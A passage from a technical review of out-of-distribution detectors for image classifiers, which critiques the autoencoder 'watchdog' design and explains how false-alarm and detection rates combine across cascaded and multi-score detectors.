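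Unlike the autoencoder here, which is frozen to preserve its usefulness as a detector, Zhao's keeps learning and would make a poor first layer. Zhao and colleagues prove that when neither network can improve further, the generated images follow the data distribution and the autoencoder gives the same error throughout it. Their theory doesn't determine the error on other images, so it gives no reason to expect outliers to have higher error.

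Freezing the generator also has a drawback. In a GAN, training keeps pushing the generator toward images that the current discriminator misclassifies. In the watchdog, the binary classifier trains only after the generator has finished, so the generator's training can't target images that the second layer would miss.

### How much of the boundary the generator covers

Amigo and colleagues say that tying each generated image to its own digit spreads the images along the boundary and prevents collapse. Tying them this way does prevent the generator from returning the same image every time, because a single image can't be at distance T from every digit. But it doesn't ensure that the images depart from the digits in different ways.

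Suppose the generator copied each digit and added the same spot of 15 white pixels in a black corner. The RMSE between digit and copy would be √(15/784) = 0.138, almost exactly T. If the autoencoder erased the spot and reproduced the digit, the reconstruction error would also be 0.138, and the loss would be close to zero. The binary classifier could then separate the two groups perfectly by checking one corner, without learning anything about clothing. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when a classifier memorised the noise they had added to its training images.

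The generator's design also limits the variety of its images. It has the same structure as the autoencoder, and Amigo and colleagues copy the encoder's weights into it and train only the decoder. Every generated image therefore depends on just 16 numbers, so the outputs lie on a surface of at most 16 dimensions. An image could depart from the digits in at least 784 − 16 = 768 other independent directions, so the generated images don't surround the digits. Whether the binary classifier recognises outliers in those other directions depends on how well it generalises from the generated images.

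The method also makes no outliers on the digits' surface. Bouman and Heskes showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct some images well even though they look like none of its training data. The first layer would accept such an image. The second layer might still flag it, but was trained only on images with a noticeable reconstruction error. Vernekar and colleagues had added a second kind of generated outlier to cover this case.

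### Results on clothing

The test used 10,000 new digits and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The autoencoder flagged 9,347 (93.5%) of the clothing images and passed the other 653 to the binary classifier.

The binary classifier outputs a probability that an image is normal, and the developer chooses how high that probability must be for the image to pass. Amigo and colleagues trained the generator and the binary classifier ten separate times. The table shows averages over the ten runs for five of the nine settings they report. Its last column adds the first layer's 9,347 detections.

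| Probability required to pass | Share of the 653 flagged | Standard deviation between runs | Digits wrongly flagged by layer two | Detection rate of both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39.8% | 9.4 points | 0% | 96.1% |
| 0.99 | 44.6% | 11.3 points | 0.001% | 96.4% |
| 0.9999 | 56.4% | 16.0 points | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| 0.999999 | 69.9% | 16.7 points | 0.75% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 77.0% | 15.1 points | 3.03% | 98.5% |

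At the most sensitive setting, the second layer catches about 503 of the 653 images on average, so both layers together miss about 150 of the 10,000. The combined detection rate is

0.9347 + (1 − 0.9347) × 0.77 = 0.98498,

or 98.5%. The journal version prints the result as 0.985981 and rounds it to 98.6%, an arithmetic slip that makes little practical difference.

The cautious setting arguably gives the better result. With a required probability of 0.9, the second layer catches about 260 of the images that the first one missed and wrongly flags no digits in any of the ten runs. The true false positive rate may not be zero, but with no false alarms among 10,000 digits, the usual 95% upper limit on it for one trained classifier is about 0.03%.

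The most sensitive setting looks much worse when outliers are rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are clothing and the rest are digits, the first layer catches about 935 of the outliers. At the most sensitive setting, the second layer catches about 50 more but also raises some 30,000 false alarms. If the second layer instead requires a probability of 0.9999, it adds about 37 outliers and raises 300 false alarms.

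That setting flags an image unless its computed probability is exactly 1, so it also depends on rounding. Requiring a probability of 0.99999999 gave identical results, probably because 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent any value between about 0.99999994 and 1. The classifier can't be made more sensitive on this scale, but a score computed directly from its logits would avoid the rounding.

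### Variation between runs

The results varied widely between runs that differed only in how the generator and the binary classifier happened to train. At the most sensitive setting, the range within one standard deviation of the average was 62% to 92% of the 653 images.

False alarms varied even more, averaging 3.03% with a standard deviation of 4.88 percentage points. Because no run can have a negative rate, a few bad runs must account for much of the average, and at least one of the ten must have wrongly flagged about 10% of the digits or more. A developer who trained the system only once could get a second layer as bad as that run's. Such large differences would be expected if each run's generator departs from the digits in its own narrow set of ways, but the paper doesn't investigate the cause.

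All ten runs also used the same autoencoder, so they don't show how results vary between autoencoders. This group's autoencoders differ a good deal. The one in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers* had an average error of about 2.4 on digits and 7.9 on clothing, while the one in Bui and Marks's later paper had about 1.05 and 6.9. Bui and Marks also tested networks in which the autoencoder shares its first layers with the digit classifier. As they gave more weight to classification in training, the average error on digits rose from 1.04 to 2.36. When they gave no weight to reconstruction, the average error was higher on digits than on clothing, 13.2 against 11.4. A new autoencoder could therefore change which outliers reach the second layer, as well as how many.

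### The first layer's false alarms

Amigo and colleagues don't report how many digits the autoencoder flags at its threshold of 5. The second layer receives only the images that pass the autoencoder, so every digit the autoencoder flags is a false alarm for the whole system. The 3.03% and 0% in the table are therefore not the system's false positive rates, and the 98.5% can't be compared with detection rates that other researchers measured at a fixed false positive rate of 5%.

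The missing rate can't be worked out from the group's other papers. The digits' average error and the threshold both differ from one autoencoder to the next, and Bui and Marks set their threshold at 6.5. The average error also isn't enough to determine how many digits have errors above 5. The 2020 paper shows the trade-off only as a curve, and it treats digits as the positive class.

Without this rate, we can't tell whether the second layer was worth adding. A developer could instead lower the first layer's threshold until the autoencoder alone flags 9,850 of the clothing images, then count how many more digits it flags. If very few digits have errors just below 5, the lower threshold would achieve the same detection rate while flagging few additional digits, with no generator or second network to train. If many digits do, the binary classifier offers a benefit that the threshold can't. The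 comparison needs only the 20,000 reconstruction errors that the experiment already produced.

The paper's conclusion goes further and says that adding the binary classifier improves detection "while reducing the false-positive rate". With the first threshold held at 5, the second layer can't reduce false positives because it only adds flags. Amigo and colleagues argue instead that the second layer lets a developer raise the first threshold, which reduces false alarms, and still catch the additional outliers that get through the first layer.

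That might work, but they didn't test it, and the second layer would have to be very good. If a higher threshold let through another 1,000 clothing images, and the second layer again caught 77% of what it received, the system would detect 96.2% of the outliers instead of 98.5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many fewer digits the first layer would wrongly reject.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer detector for classifiers whose training images all come from one narrow field, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. The first layer uses DINOv2, a network already trained on a wide variety of images, and flags an input whose features are far from those of the training images. Its threshold accepts 99% of the training images, so a developer can expect false alarms on about 1% of similar new ones. The second layer is an ordinary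 OOD detector that uses the classifier's own features.

They report results for each layer alone and for both together. The table gives the false positive rate at 95% detection, averaged over ten training datasets, with nearest-neighbour distance as the second layer's score. Outliers from the same field come from classes they held out of training.

| Detector | Outliers from other fields | Outliers from the same field |
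|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Second layer alone | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Both layers | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The combination detects nearly all distant outliers, but it does no better on near ones than the second layer alone. The first layer alone is slightly better on outliers from other fields. Reporting only a combined detection rate would not have shown either result.

Yang and colleagues also report a case where the first threshold was a poor fit. An eleventh dataset, of rocks, had some unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, so accepting 99% of the training images required a very loose threshold. At that threshold, the false positive rate for outliers from other fields was 52.5%. Accepting 98% reduced it to 27.9%. Amigo and colleagues give results for only one first threshold and don't explain why they chose it.

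### One kind of outlier, and how T was chosen

Fashion-MNIST's clothing images are a weak test for a layer that specialises in outliers close to the data. Researchers disagree about whether Fashion-MNIST is near to MNIST or far from it, but the autoencoder alone flags 93.5% of the images, so most are evidently easy to detect. The images that both layers missed had angles, ovals and strokes like those of handwriting, which suggests that handwritten letters, or digits left out of training, would be much harder to detect.

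A detector that does well on one outlier dataset can do poorly on another. Vernekar and colleagues' detector, for example, did far worse on unfamiliar digits than on handwritten letters. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues test every detector in their benchmark on at least five outlier datasets. The watchdog's 653 difficult images all come from the same ten types of garment.

Amigo and colleagues chose T = 0.1375 from a grid of values because it gave the best final results, but they don't say which data they used to measure those results. If they used the Fashion-MNIST test images, they tuned the generator to the same outliers used in the final test, and the reported detection rates are probably too high. Using other outliers, or generated ones, would avoid this problem.

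Tuning on test outliers was common at the time. Zhang and colleagues name several well-known detectors whose designers did it, and their benchmark supplies separate validation outliers to avoid "overoptimistic results". For the CIFAR training sets, these are 1,000 images from 20 classes that appear in none of the tests. The watchdog's designers could similarly have tuned T on handwritten letters and tested on clothing.

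Using separate validation outliers doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the results also depend on which validation set is chosen. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, 2026) tuned several recent detectors on different outlier sets and tested them on the same outliers. The false positive rate at 95% detection varied enough that the ranking of the detectors could change.

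Their alternative uses only normal data. It hides a few classes, trains a network on the rest, and treats the hidden classes as outliers when choosing the detector's settings. It repeats this with different hidden classes and keeps the settings that work best on average. For the watchdog, this would mean training on nine digits at a time and choosing the T that best detects the tenth. This would also be a fairer test of near-OOD detection, but it would take much more computation because each repetition needs a new autoencoder, generator and binary classifier.

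When T is the only setting to tune, the extra effort might not be worthwhile. Mondal and colleagues found that hiding classes worked clearly better than simpler stand-ins, such as images of random noise, for detectors with many settings to tune, but only about as well for detectors with few.

### The traffic-sign version

Bui and colleagues applied the same design to colour photographs in 2021. Their normal data were German traffic signs from GTSRB, with about 39,000 training images in 43 classes and 12,600 test images. The outliers were 10,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some sign classes have few examples, so they added rotated, cropped, flipped and greyscale copies when training the autoencoder.

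They replaced the squared pixel error with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμ_y + C₁)(2σₓ_y + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μ_y² + C₁)(σₓ² + σ_y² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average pixel value of an image, σ² its variance, σₓ_y the covariance between the two images, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Two identical images score 1. Halving every pixel value in one of them lowers the score to about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The paper prints a plus sign between the two brackets in the numerator, but they should be multiplied, because adding them would generally not give identical images a score of 1.

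A high score now means a good reconstruction, so the first layer flags images that score below the threshold. Bui and colleagues considered anything from 0.83 to 0.87 suitable and chose 0.85. They list scores for only eight images:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.9303, 0.9715, 0.9184, 0.8903 |
| CIFAR | 0.7488, 0.7767, 0.8624, 0.8318 |

At a threshold of 0.85, the first layer accepts all four signs but also the third CIFAR image. 0.87 would separate the eight images perfectly, and 0.83 would let a second CIFAR image through. Eight examples are far too few to choose between these values. The paper includes an ROC curve for the autoencoder but doesn't give the detection rate or the false positive rate at 0.85.

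The generator's target score was 0.90, so the first layer again accepts its images. Their scores are also in the same range as those of the real signs, since one of the four listed signs scores 0.8903, below the target. The binary classifier therefore has to use some difference other than reconstruction quality to separate generated images from real signs.

Bui and colleagues tested the binary classifier on generated images held out from its training. This measures how well the classifier recognises images from the same generator that produced its training examples, which could be easy if the generator leaves a consistent trace in them. It doesn't measure how many CIFAR images the second layer catches after the first has missed them, which is the figure that made the MNIST experiment informative.

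The final test placed both layers in front of the sign classifier and used the mixture of signs and CIFAR images as input. Only 38.7% of the mixture is signs, so without a detector even a perfect classifier could not exceed that accuracy. Bui and colleagues report about 33%. They present the improvement from adding the watchdog as ROC curves, with no table of rates. The guarded system does better than the unguarded one, but all of that gain could come from the first layer, because there is no curve for the sign classifier guarded by the autoencoder alone.

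## How error rates combine across layers

A system with two detectors in sequence can flag an input when at least one detector flags it (the any-layer rule) or only when both do (the all-layers rule). Compared with the first detector alone, the any-layer rule catches more outliers but raises more false alarms, while the all-layers rule raises fewer false alarms but catches fewer outliers. Whether either rule beats a single detector with a well-chosen threshold depends largely on how often the two detectors make the same mistakes.

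### The two formulas

Let d₁ be the first layer's detection rate and f₁ its false positive rate. Under the any-layer rule, the second layer only has to check the inputs that the first one accepts. It receives a share 1 − d₁ of the outliers and flags a share d₂ of those, so the total detection rate is

d = d₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂.

The same reasoning for in-distribution inputs gives

f = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂.

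The rates d₂ and f₂ apply only to inputs that passed the first layer. Neither added term can be negative, so a second layer can raise both totals but never lower them. The layers in Amigo and colleagues' watchdog combine this way, so their rates of 93.5% and 77% give a total of 98.5%.

Under the all-layers rule, the second layer checks only the inputs that the first one flags, and it can only clear them. The totals are then products:

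d = d₁d₂ and f = f₁f₂,

where d₂ and f₂ are now rates among the flagged inputs. Two layers that each detect 95% of outliers and wrongly flag 1% of normal inputs would together detect 90.25% and wrongly flag 0.01%. With one outlier per 1,000 inputs, 90% of the alarms would then be real, compared with 9% for the first layer alone.

Face detection is the classic use of the product rule. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection Using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, search a photograph by testing a great many small regions, very few of which contain a face. Each region passes through a series of classifiers, and the detector reports a face only if all of them accept it. Suppose there are ten stages, and each accepts 99% of the faces and 30% of the other regions that reach it. The whole series then accepts

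0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of faces and 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006% of other regions.

Ten fairly weak classifiers therefore combine into a very selective one. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones recommend this design for any search in which the target is rare. Regions that reach later stages are harder to classify because they look most like faces.

Swapping the normal and outlier classes turns one rule into the other. If faces count as the normal class and all other regions as outliers, the same ten stages follow the any-layer rule. Each stage flags 1% of normal inputs and 70% of outliers, and together they flag 9.6% of normal inputs and 99.9994% of outliers.

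### When a second layer is worth adding

A higher detection rate doesn't justify a second layer by itself, because lowering the first layer's threshold would also raise it. Let D(f) be the first layer's detection rate when its threshold gives a false positive rate of f. Under the any-layer rule, adding the second layer is better than moving the threshold only if

d₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂ > D(f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂).

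The left side is the detection rate of the two layers together. The right side is the detection rate the first layer could achieve alone with the same number of false alarms.

The toy detector used earlier to explain the ROC curve can serve as the first layer. At a threshold of 3, it flags 80 of 100 outliers and 10 of 100 normal inputs, so 20 outliers and 90 normal inputs reach the second layer. The table compares two possible second layers. Layer A flags 15 of the 20 outliers and 3 of the 90 normal inputs, while layer B flags 12 of the outliers and 15 of the normal inputs.

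| Detector | Outliers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, threshold 3 | 80 | 10 |
| First layer, threshold 2 | 95 | 25 |
| Threshold 3, then layer A | 95 | 13 |
| Threshold 3, then layer B | 92 | 25 |

Layer A is worth adding because it catches as many extra outliers as lowering the threshold does, with 12 fewer false alarms. Layer B is not worth adding, even though it flags 60% of the outliers it receives and only 17% of the normal inputs. Lowering the threshold instead catches three more outliers for the same number of false alarms and needs no second network. This is true however rare outliers are.

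The all-layers rule should likewise be compared with raising the threshold. Raising it from 2 to 3 cuts false alarms from 25 to 10 but also cuts detections from 95 to 80. Keeping the threshold at 2 and adding a second layer that cleared 15 of the false alarms and wrongly released only 5 outliers would be better, because it would also leave 10 false alarms but keep 90 detections.

The combination should also beat either detector used alone, which Yang and colleagues' did not do on outliers from other fields.

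### Correlated errors

Developers often measure each detector's error rates separately on all inputs and then put those rates into the formulas. This gives the right totals only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and likewise for false alarms.

Suppose that each of two detectors, tested alone, catches 80% of outliers and wrongly flags 10% of normal inputs. Depending on how their errors overlap, the combined rates can be very different:

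| Misses | False alarms | Any-layer detection | Any-layer false positives | All-layers detection | All-layers false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 96% | 19% | 64% | 1% |
| Identical | Identical | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Identical | Independent | 80% | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| Independent | Identical | 96% | 10% | 64% | 10% |

Under the any-layer rule, the worst case is a pair of detectors that miss the same outliers but raise false alarms on different normal inputs. The second detector then nearly doubles the false alarms and catches no new outliers. The same pair is ideal under the all-layers rule, because both detectors flag the same outliers and neither flags the other's false alarms.

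Even layer A could be worthless if it tends to miss the same outliers as the first layer. Suppose its 75% detection rate applied to all 100 outliers, and it caught only 3 of the 20 that the first layer missed. Together, the two layers would catch 83 outliers and raise 13 false alarms. The first layer alone could match this result by also flagging a random fifth of the inputs that score 3, since 15 outliers and 15 normal inputs have that score.

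The gain from adding a layer can also shrink gradually as the layers' scores become more correlated. For example, suppose two scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered around 0 for normal inputs and 2 for outliers. At a false positive rate of 5%, one score detects 63.9% of outliers. If the scores vary independently within each class, using both under the any-layer rule detects 76.8% at the same total false positive rate. If they always rise and fall together, the second score adds no information, so the detection rate stays at 63.9%. With partial correlation, the detection rate falls between these two values.

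In *DSDE*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained seven classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used the nearest-neighbour distance in each as an OOD score. They set each threshold to flag 5% of normal images. A rule that flags an image if any of the seven scores exceeds its threshold flagged 30.1% of normal images, almost exactly the 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30.2% expected if the false alarms were independent.

The misses were far from independent. On SVHN house numbers, the seven networks separately missed between 2.4% and 35.0% of the outliers. Multiplying the seven rates predicts that all seven would miss only 0.0003% of the images, but they missed 0.16%, more than 500 times as many. Some house numbers were evidently hard for all seven networks to detect. Together the networks still detected 99.84% of the outliers, but they also raised false alarms on 30% of normal inputs, which few applications could tolerate.

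### Several scores under one false-alarm limit

Multiple testing is the branch of statistics that deals with this build-up of false alarms. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, gives each of K scores a false-alarm limit of α/K, where α is the limit for all the scores combined. With seven scores and a combined limit of 5%, each score may flag at most 0.71% of normal inputs. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% however the scores are correlated.

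The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which can also limit false alarms across a batch of inputs, gives more weight to agreement between scores. For a single input, it sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and flags the input if, for some i,

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα/K.

With seven scores and a limit of 5%, an input is flagged if one p-value is below 0.71%, two are below 1.43%, and so on up to all seven below 5%. This version controls false alarms if the scores are independent or positively correlated in some ways. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, allows for any correlation by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

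Geng and colleagues also estimate π₀, the share of networks that score the input as normal, and divide each limit by it. If π₀ is a half, the limits double, so an input that many networks score as abnormal needs less extreme scores to be flagged. The table compares this method, DSDE, with other ways of combining the seven networks. The last column is an average over five outlier datasets.

| Rule | Normal images flagged | Outliers missed |
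|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Any of the seven | 30.1% | 0.2% |
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| DSDE | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| At least four of the seven | 0.02% | 12.1% |

At a false positive rate of about 5%, the combined networks missed at most half as many out-of-distribution inputs as the best single network. DSDE did only slightly better than the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and flagged slightly more normal images.

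Majority voting may be the best rule in the table when outliers are rare, although Geng and colleagues reject it because it misses too many of them. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, voting would raise 879 correct alarms and about 200 false ones per million inputs. DSDE would catch 967 outliers but raise about 51,000 false alarms. The voting estimate is uncertain because its false positive rate of 0.02% represents only two images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The false positive rates of all the combined rules are also within 0.1 percentage points of what they would be if the networks made errors independently, which is surprising for networks trained on the same photographs. If several networks wrongly flagged the same unusual images, voting would raise more false alarms.

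Magesh and colleagues combine different kinds of score from one network, and give an example in which adding the scores fails. Suppose an outlier raises one score by 2 standard deviations and lowers another by 2. The sum then has the same distribution as for normal inputs, so at a false positive rate of 5% it detects only 5% of these outliers. The any-layer rule still detects 52%, because one score is unusually high. But if the outlier raises both scores by 2, the sum detects 88% and the any-layer rule 77%. The any-layer rule is safer when nobody knows how outliers will affect the scores.

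Their procedure computes a conformal p-value for each score and flags the input if, for some i,

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα / [K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)].

The sum allows for any correlation between the scores, and the small number ε allows for chance variation in the calibration set. With enough calibration data, the true false positive rate stays below α with a chosen probability. This protection requires strict limits. For 11 scores and α = 10%, even with ε close to 0, a single score can flag an input on its own only if its p-value is below about 0.30%, compared with 0.91% under Bonferroni. The procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni only when at least four scores have low p-values.

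They tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers using the Mahalanobis and energy scores described earlier and the Gram score, which measures whether the correlations between a network's features fall outside the ranges found in training. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 10% for one network design, DenseNet. The last column combines nine scores: four Mahalanobis and four Gram scores from different layers, and one energy score.

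| Outliers | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.0% | 90.0% | 42.4% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 82.8% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| LSUN | 84.1% | 81.8% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 83.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 96.3% |

The energy score is the best single score on three datasets but misses more than half of the house-number images. The combination does well on all four datasets. With a second network design, ResNet34, the combination detected 97.0% to 98.0% of out-of-distribution inputs. Some of the gain comes from extra information rather than the testing procedure, because the Mahalanobis score tested on its own used only one layer of the network. A combination of only the four Mahalanobis scores detected 93.2% to 96.4%.

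Adding a weak score can lower the detection rate because every score uses part of the false-alarm limit. Removing the Gram scores raised the combination's detection rate from 97.2% to 98.1% on the ImageNet outliers, and also raised it slightly on LSUN and iSUN.

A developer who has examples of outliers can train a network to combine the scores instead. *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques* (Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski, 2023) did this with 15 scores, pairing each of three types of detector with each of five ways of summarising a network's features. No single type was always best. For one CIFAR-10 network, a score based on local density had a higher AUROC than the softmax score on house numbers (95.8% against 92.2%), but a lower one on CIFAR-100 images (82.5% against 87.2%). The trained combination beat the individual detectors on most benchmarks, but its training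 examples included outliers from the same datasets as the test, which a developer would not normally have.

Multiple-testing corrections tighten each limit as the number of tests grows. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Sekeh and Wisell, 2026) proves that leaving the limit fixed causes problems for models that learn new sets of classes over time. The detector compares an image with a text prototype for each known class and accepts the image if its highest similarity reaches a threshold. When the model learns more classes, the detector adds their prototypes to the comparison, which can raise an image's highest similarity but can't lower it. With a fixed threshold, the detector therefore accepts all the outliers it accepted before, and possibly more.

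This works like the all-layers rule because the detector flags an image only if no prototype matches it. This makes false alarms rarer but misses more common. In Sekeh and Wisell's setting, the outliers are images from environments the model learned earlier but no longer works in, so some prototypes in the pool describe those images. If their highest similarity to any prototype averages at least m, and the threshold ℓ is below m, the detector accepts at least a share (m − ℓ)/(1 − ℓ) of them. For example, if m is 0.8 and ℓ is 0.6, it accepts at least half. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but flag more images from the current environment.

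### Filter statistics

Staged detectors differ in what each stage receives and in how the stages' decisions combine. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) describes a cascade that detects photographs slightly altered to mislead a classifier. Its stages follow the classifier's convolutional layers, which apply many small filters to the image. For each filter, the detector records the minimum, maximum and quartiles of the outputs, and how far the outputs spread along the main directions of variation in normal images.

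A simple classifier at each stage uses these statistics to decide whether the image is normal. Images it confidently accepts leave the cascade. The rest move to the next stage, which uses its own layer's statistics and those from earlier stages. The cascade flags an image only if no stage clears it, so it follows the all-layers rule. For AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, Li and Li set the thresholds to keep 97% of the altered images at each stage. Five such stages would keep 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% of them, which fits their report that the cascade detects more than 85%.

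On AlexNet, the cascade classified 83.4% of images correctly, compared with 79.0% for the best single layer. On VGG-16, a deeper network, the figures were 90.7% and 84.1%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the test set had 5,000 normal images and 2,000 altered ones, so a detector that flagged nothing would be right 71% of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of working in stages, because later stages have statistics from several layers. One classifier trained on all those statistics at once might do just as well.

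### General features before specialised ones

Yang and colleagues argue that training on images from one narrow field removes information a detector needs, so they give their two layers different features. For example, recognising that an image is an X-ray does not help a classifier tell diseases apart if all its training images are X-rays. They prove that if training kept only the information useful for predicting the labels, the features would contain no information about the field. The classifier might then confuse an image from a completely different field with one of its own classes. Real training may not remove all of this information, and the experiments measure only how well the features support detection.

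Their first layer avoids the problem by using DINOv2's general features, and only the second relies on the specialised classifier. Two detectors that use such different features are less likely to miss the same outliers than two that use the same features.

For a classifier of colon tissue, adding the first layer to the second reduced the FPR95 on chest X-ray outliers from 12.4% to 0.2% with the nearest-neighbour score, and from 41.0% to 0.4% with ReAct, which limits unusually strong activations inside the network. Yang and colleagues chose chest X-rays partly to check that the first layer could separate two medical fields that DINOv2 had probably not encountered.

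The choice of second score matters even for outliers that the first layer detects well. For outliers from other fields, adding the first layer lowered the average FPR95 across ten training sets from 47.7% to 4.1% with ReAct as the second score, but only from 16.2% to 11.8% with a Mahalanobis score.

When the detectors filter in sequence, the general one classifies distant inputs and the specialised one classifies most of the rest. Averaging their scores would be simpler, but Yang and colleagues argue that it would weaken both, because each detector is poor at the other's task and its errors would make the better score less reliable.

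### Four gates from far to near

In *SeNeDiF-OOD*, Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to four stages, starting with the most distant outliers and moving to nearer ones. They built the system for MonuMAI, an app that recognises four architectural styles in photographs of monuments. Users also send the app pictures of statues, ordinary buildings and much else.

Each gate answers a narrower question than the one before, and an image must pass all four. In this report's terms, that is the any-layer rule:

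1. The photograph gate uses an OOD detector on an ImageNet classifier to remove images such as handwritten digits and plain textures.
2. The building gate is an ordinary classifier trained on 50,000 images of buildings and 50,000 of other things.
3. The monument gate separates monuments from buildings of no architectural importance.
4. The style gate uses MonuMAI's own classifier, which the team trained further by outlier exposure on monuments in other styles. It rejects an image if the classifier's probabilities are spread too evenly over the four styles.

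The table shows how each gate did on its own task. The rejection rates for the building and style gates follow from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Gate | Suitable images accepted | Unsuitable images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 97.8% | 90.3% |
| Building | 98.0% | 87% |
| Monument | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Style | 81.2% | 95% |

The final test used 1,038 monuments in the four known styles and 5,316 outliers. The cascade detected about 98% of the outliers but wrongly rejected 23.8% of the known-style monuments. The original app, which rejects an image only if it finds no architectural elements, detected about 75% of the outliers and wrongly rejected 10.1% of the monuments. The cascade also had a higher AUROC, 96.4% against 92.7%, so a stricter threshold alone doesn't explain the improvement.

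Small losses at each gate add up. The monument gate accepted 94.2% of known-style monuments, slightly more than its overall rate. Multiplying this by the other three gates' acceptance rates predicts that 73.3% of known-style monuments would pass every gate, and 76.3% did. This small difference could arise because the photograph and building gates' rates include other kinds of image, or because some unusual monuments fail at more than one gate.

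Most of the false alarms probably come from the style gate, which rejects 18.8% of known-style monuments when tested alone. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for known styles, which should reject only about 5%. The calibration images were probably easier than the test photographs, many of which came from the app's users. Better calibration might therefore reduce false alarms more than reordering the gates would, but it would also let more outliers through.

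Detection may also be weaker on near-OOD inputs than the overall rate suggests. Only 781 of the outliers, or 15%, were monuments in unfamiliar styles. The cascade accepted roughly 106 outliers, and if all of them came from this group, it missed about 14% of the group. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues don't test the style gate alone on the full mixture of images, so it is unclear how much the other three gates add. A practical advantage of the stages over a single score is that each rejected image comes with a reason, such as "not a building", and experts can review images with unfamiliar styles as possible new classes.

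### Savings in computation

If the layers and their thresholds are fixed, reversing their order doesn't change which inputs the system flags. It can change the cost. If the first layer costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and a share q of the inputs reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + qc₂.

When outliers are rare, q is close to 1 − f₁ under the any-layer rule and close to f₁ under the all-layers rule. Suppose the first layer wrongly flags 10% of normal inputs and uses one unit of compute per input, while the second layer uses ten. Running both layers on every input takes 11 units per input. The any-layer rule lowers the average only to about 10, because most inputs are normal and need both checks. The all-layers rule lowers it to about 2.

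Staged detection suits the search for faces. One of Viola and Jones's simple classifiers can discard about 60% of the regions without faces in around 20 basic operations, while missing fewer than 1% of the faces. The detector then uses more computation on the few promising regions. Viola and Jones report that it processes 15 images per second.

Li and Li found a similar advantage with VGG-16, where the first stage could clear more than 80% of normal images. Even if the remaining images went through all nine stages, a normal image would need only about 2.6 stages on average. This reduces computation only in the detector, because the classifier still has to run all its layers to label a cleared image.

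The any-layer designs save less computation. Yang and colleagues' detector runs DINOv2 on every input and the specialised classifier on nearly every normal one. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues say early rejection lowers the load on MonuMAI's server, but they give no timings. Their photograph gate runs a large ImageNet network on every image, so the cascade saves computation only if it rejects enough images before they reach the later gates and the app's object detector.

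## Training detectors to withstand deliberate small changes to an input

The error rates given so far are for inputs that nobody has tampered with. Someone who wants to mislead a detector can make a small change to an input, chosen to shift the detector's score. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a detector accepts an altered picture of a mailbox and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. A detector can also make the opposite error and reject an altered picture of a real stop sign. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and they are different from the adversarially generated images that a GAN produces.

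Researchers usually limit the change to any one pixel to some small amount ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Deliberate changes this small can still easily mislead a detector that tolerates random noise, because their effects add up across the many values in an image. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of 8/255 mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017. If all the changes push the score the same way, they move it by 0.96.

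With the two bell curves used earlier, centred on 0 for normal inputs and 2 for outliers, the AUROC is 92.1% when no inputs are altered. If somebody can raise every normal input's score by 1 and lower every outlier's by 1, the curves coincide and the AUROC falls to 50%. With shifts of 2 it falls to 7.9%, because an altered outlier then usually scores lower than an altered normal input. If only one group shifts by 1, the AUROC is 76.0%, so results depend heavily on which inputs the testers alter.

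### Why generated outliers don't prevent this

Training on examples near the edge of the distribution teaches a detector what score to give those examples. It doesn't limit how quickly the score changes around them, so a detector that scores every training example correctly can still be wrong a short distance away. Training on outliers close to normal data may make this worse, since the score has to rise more steeply to separate the two.

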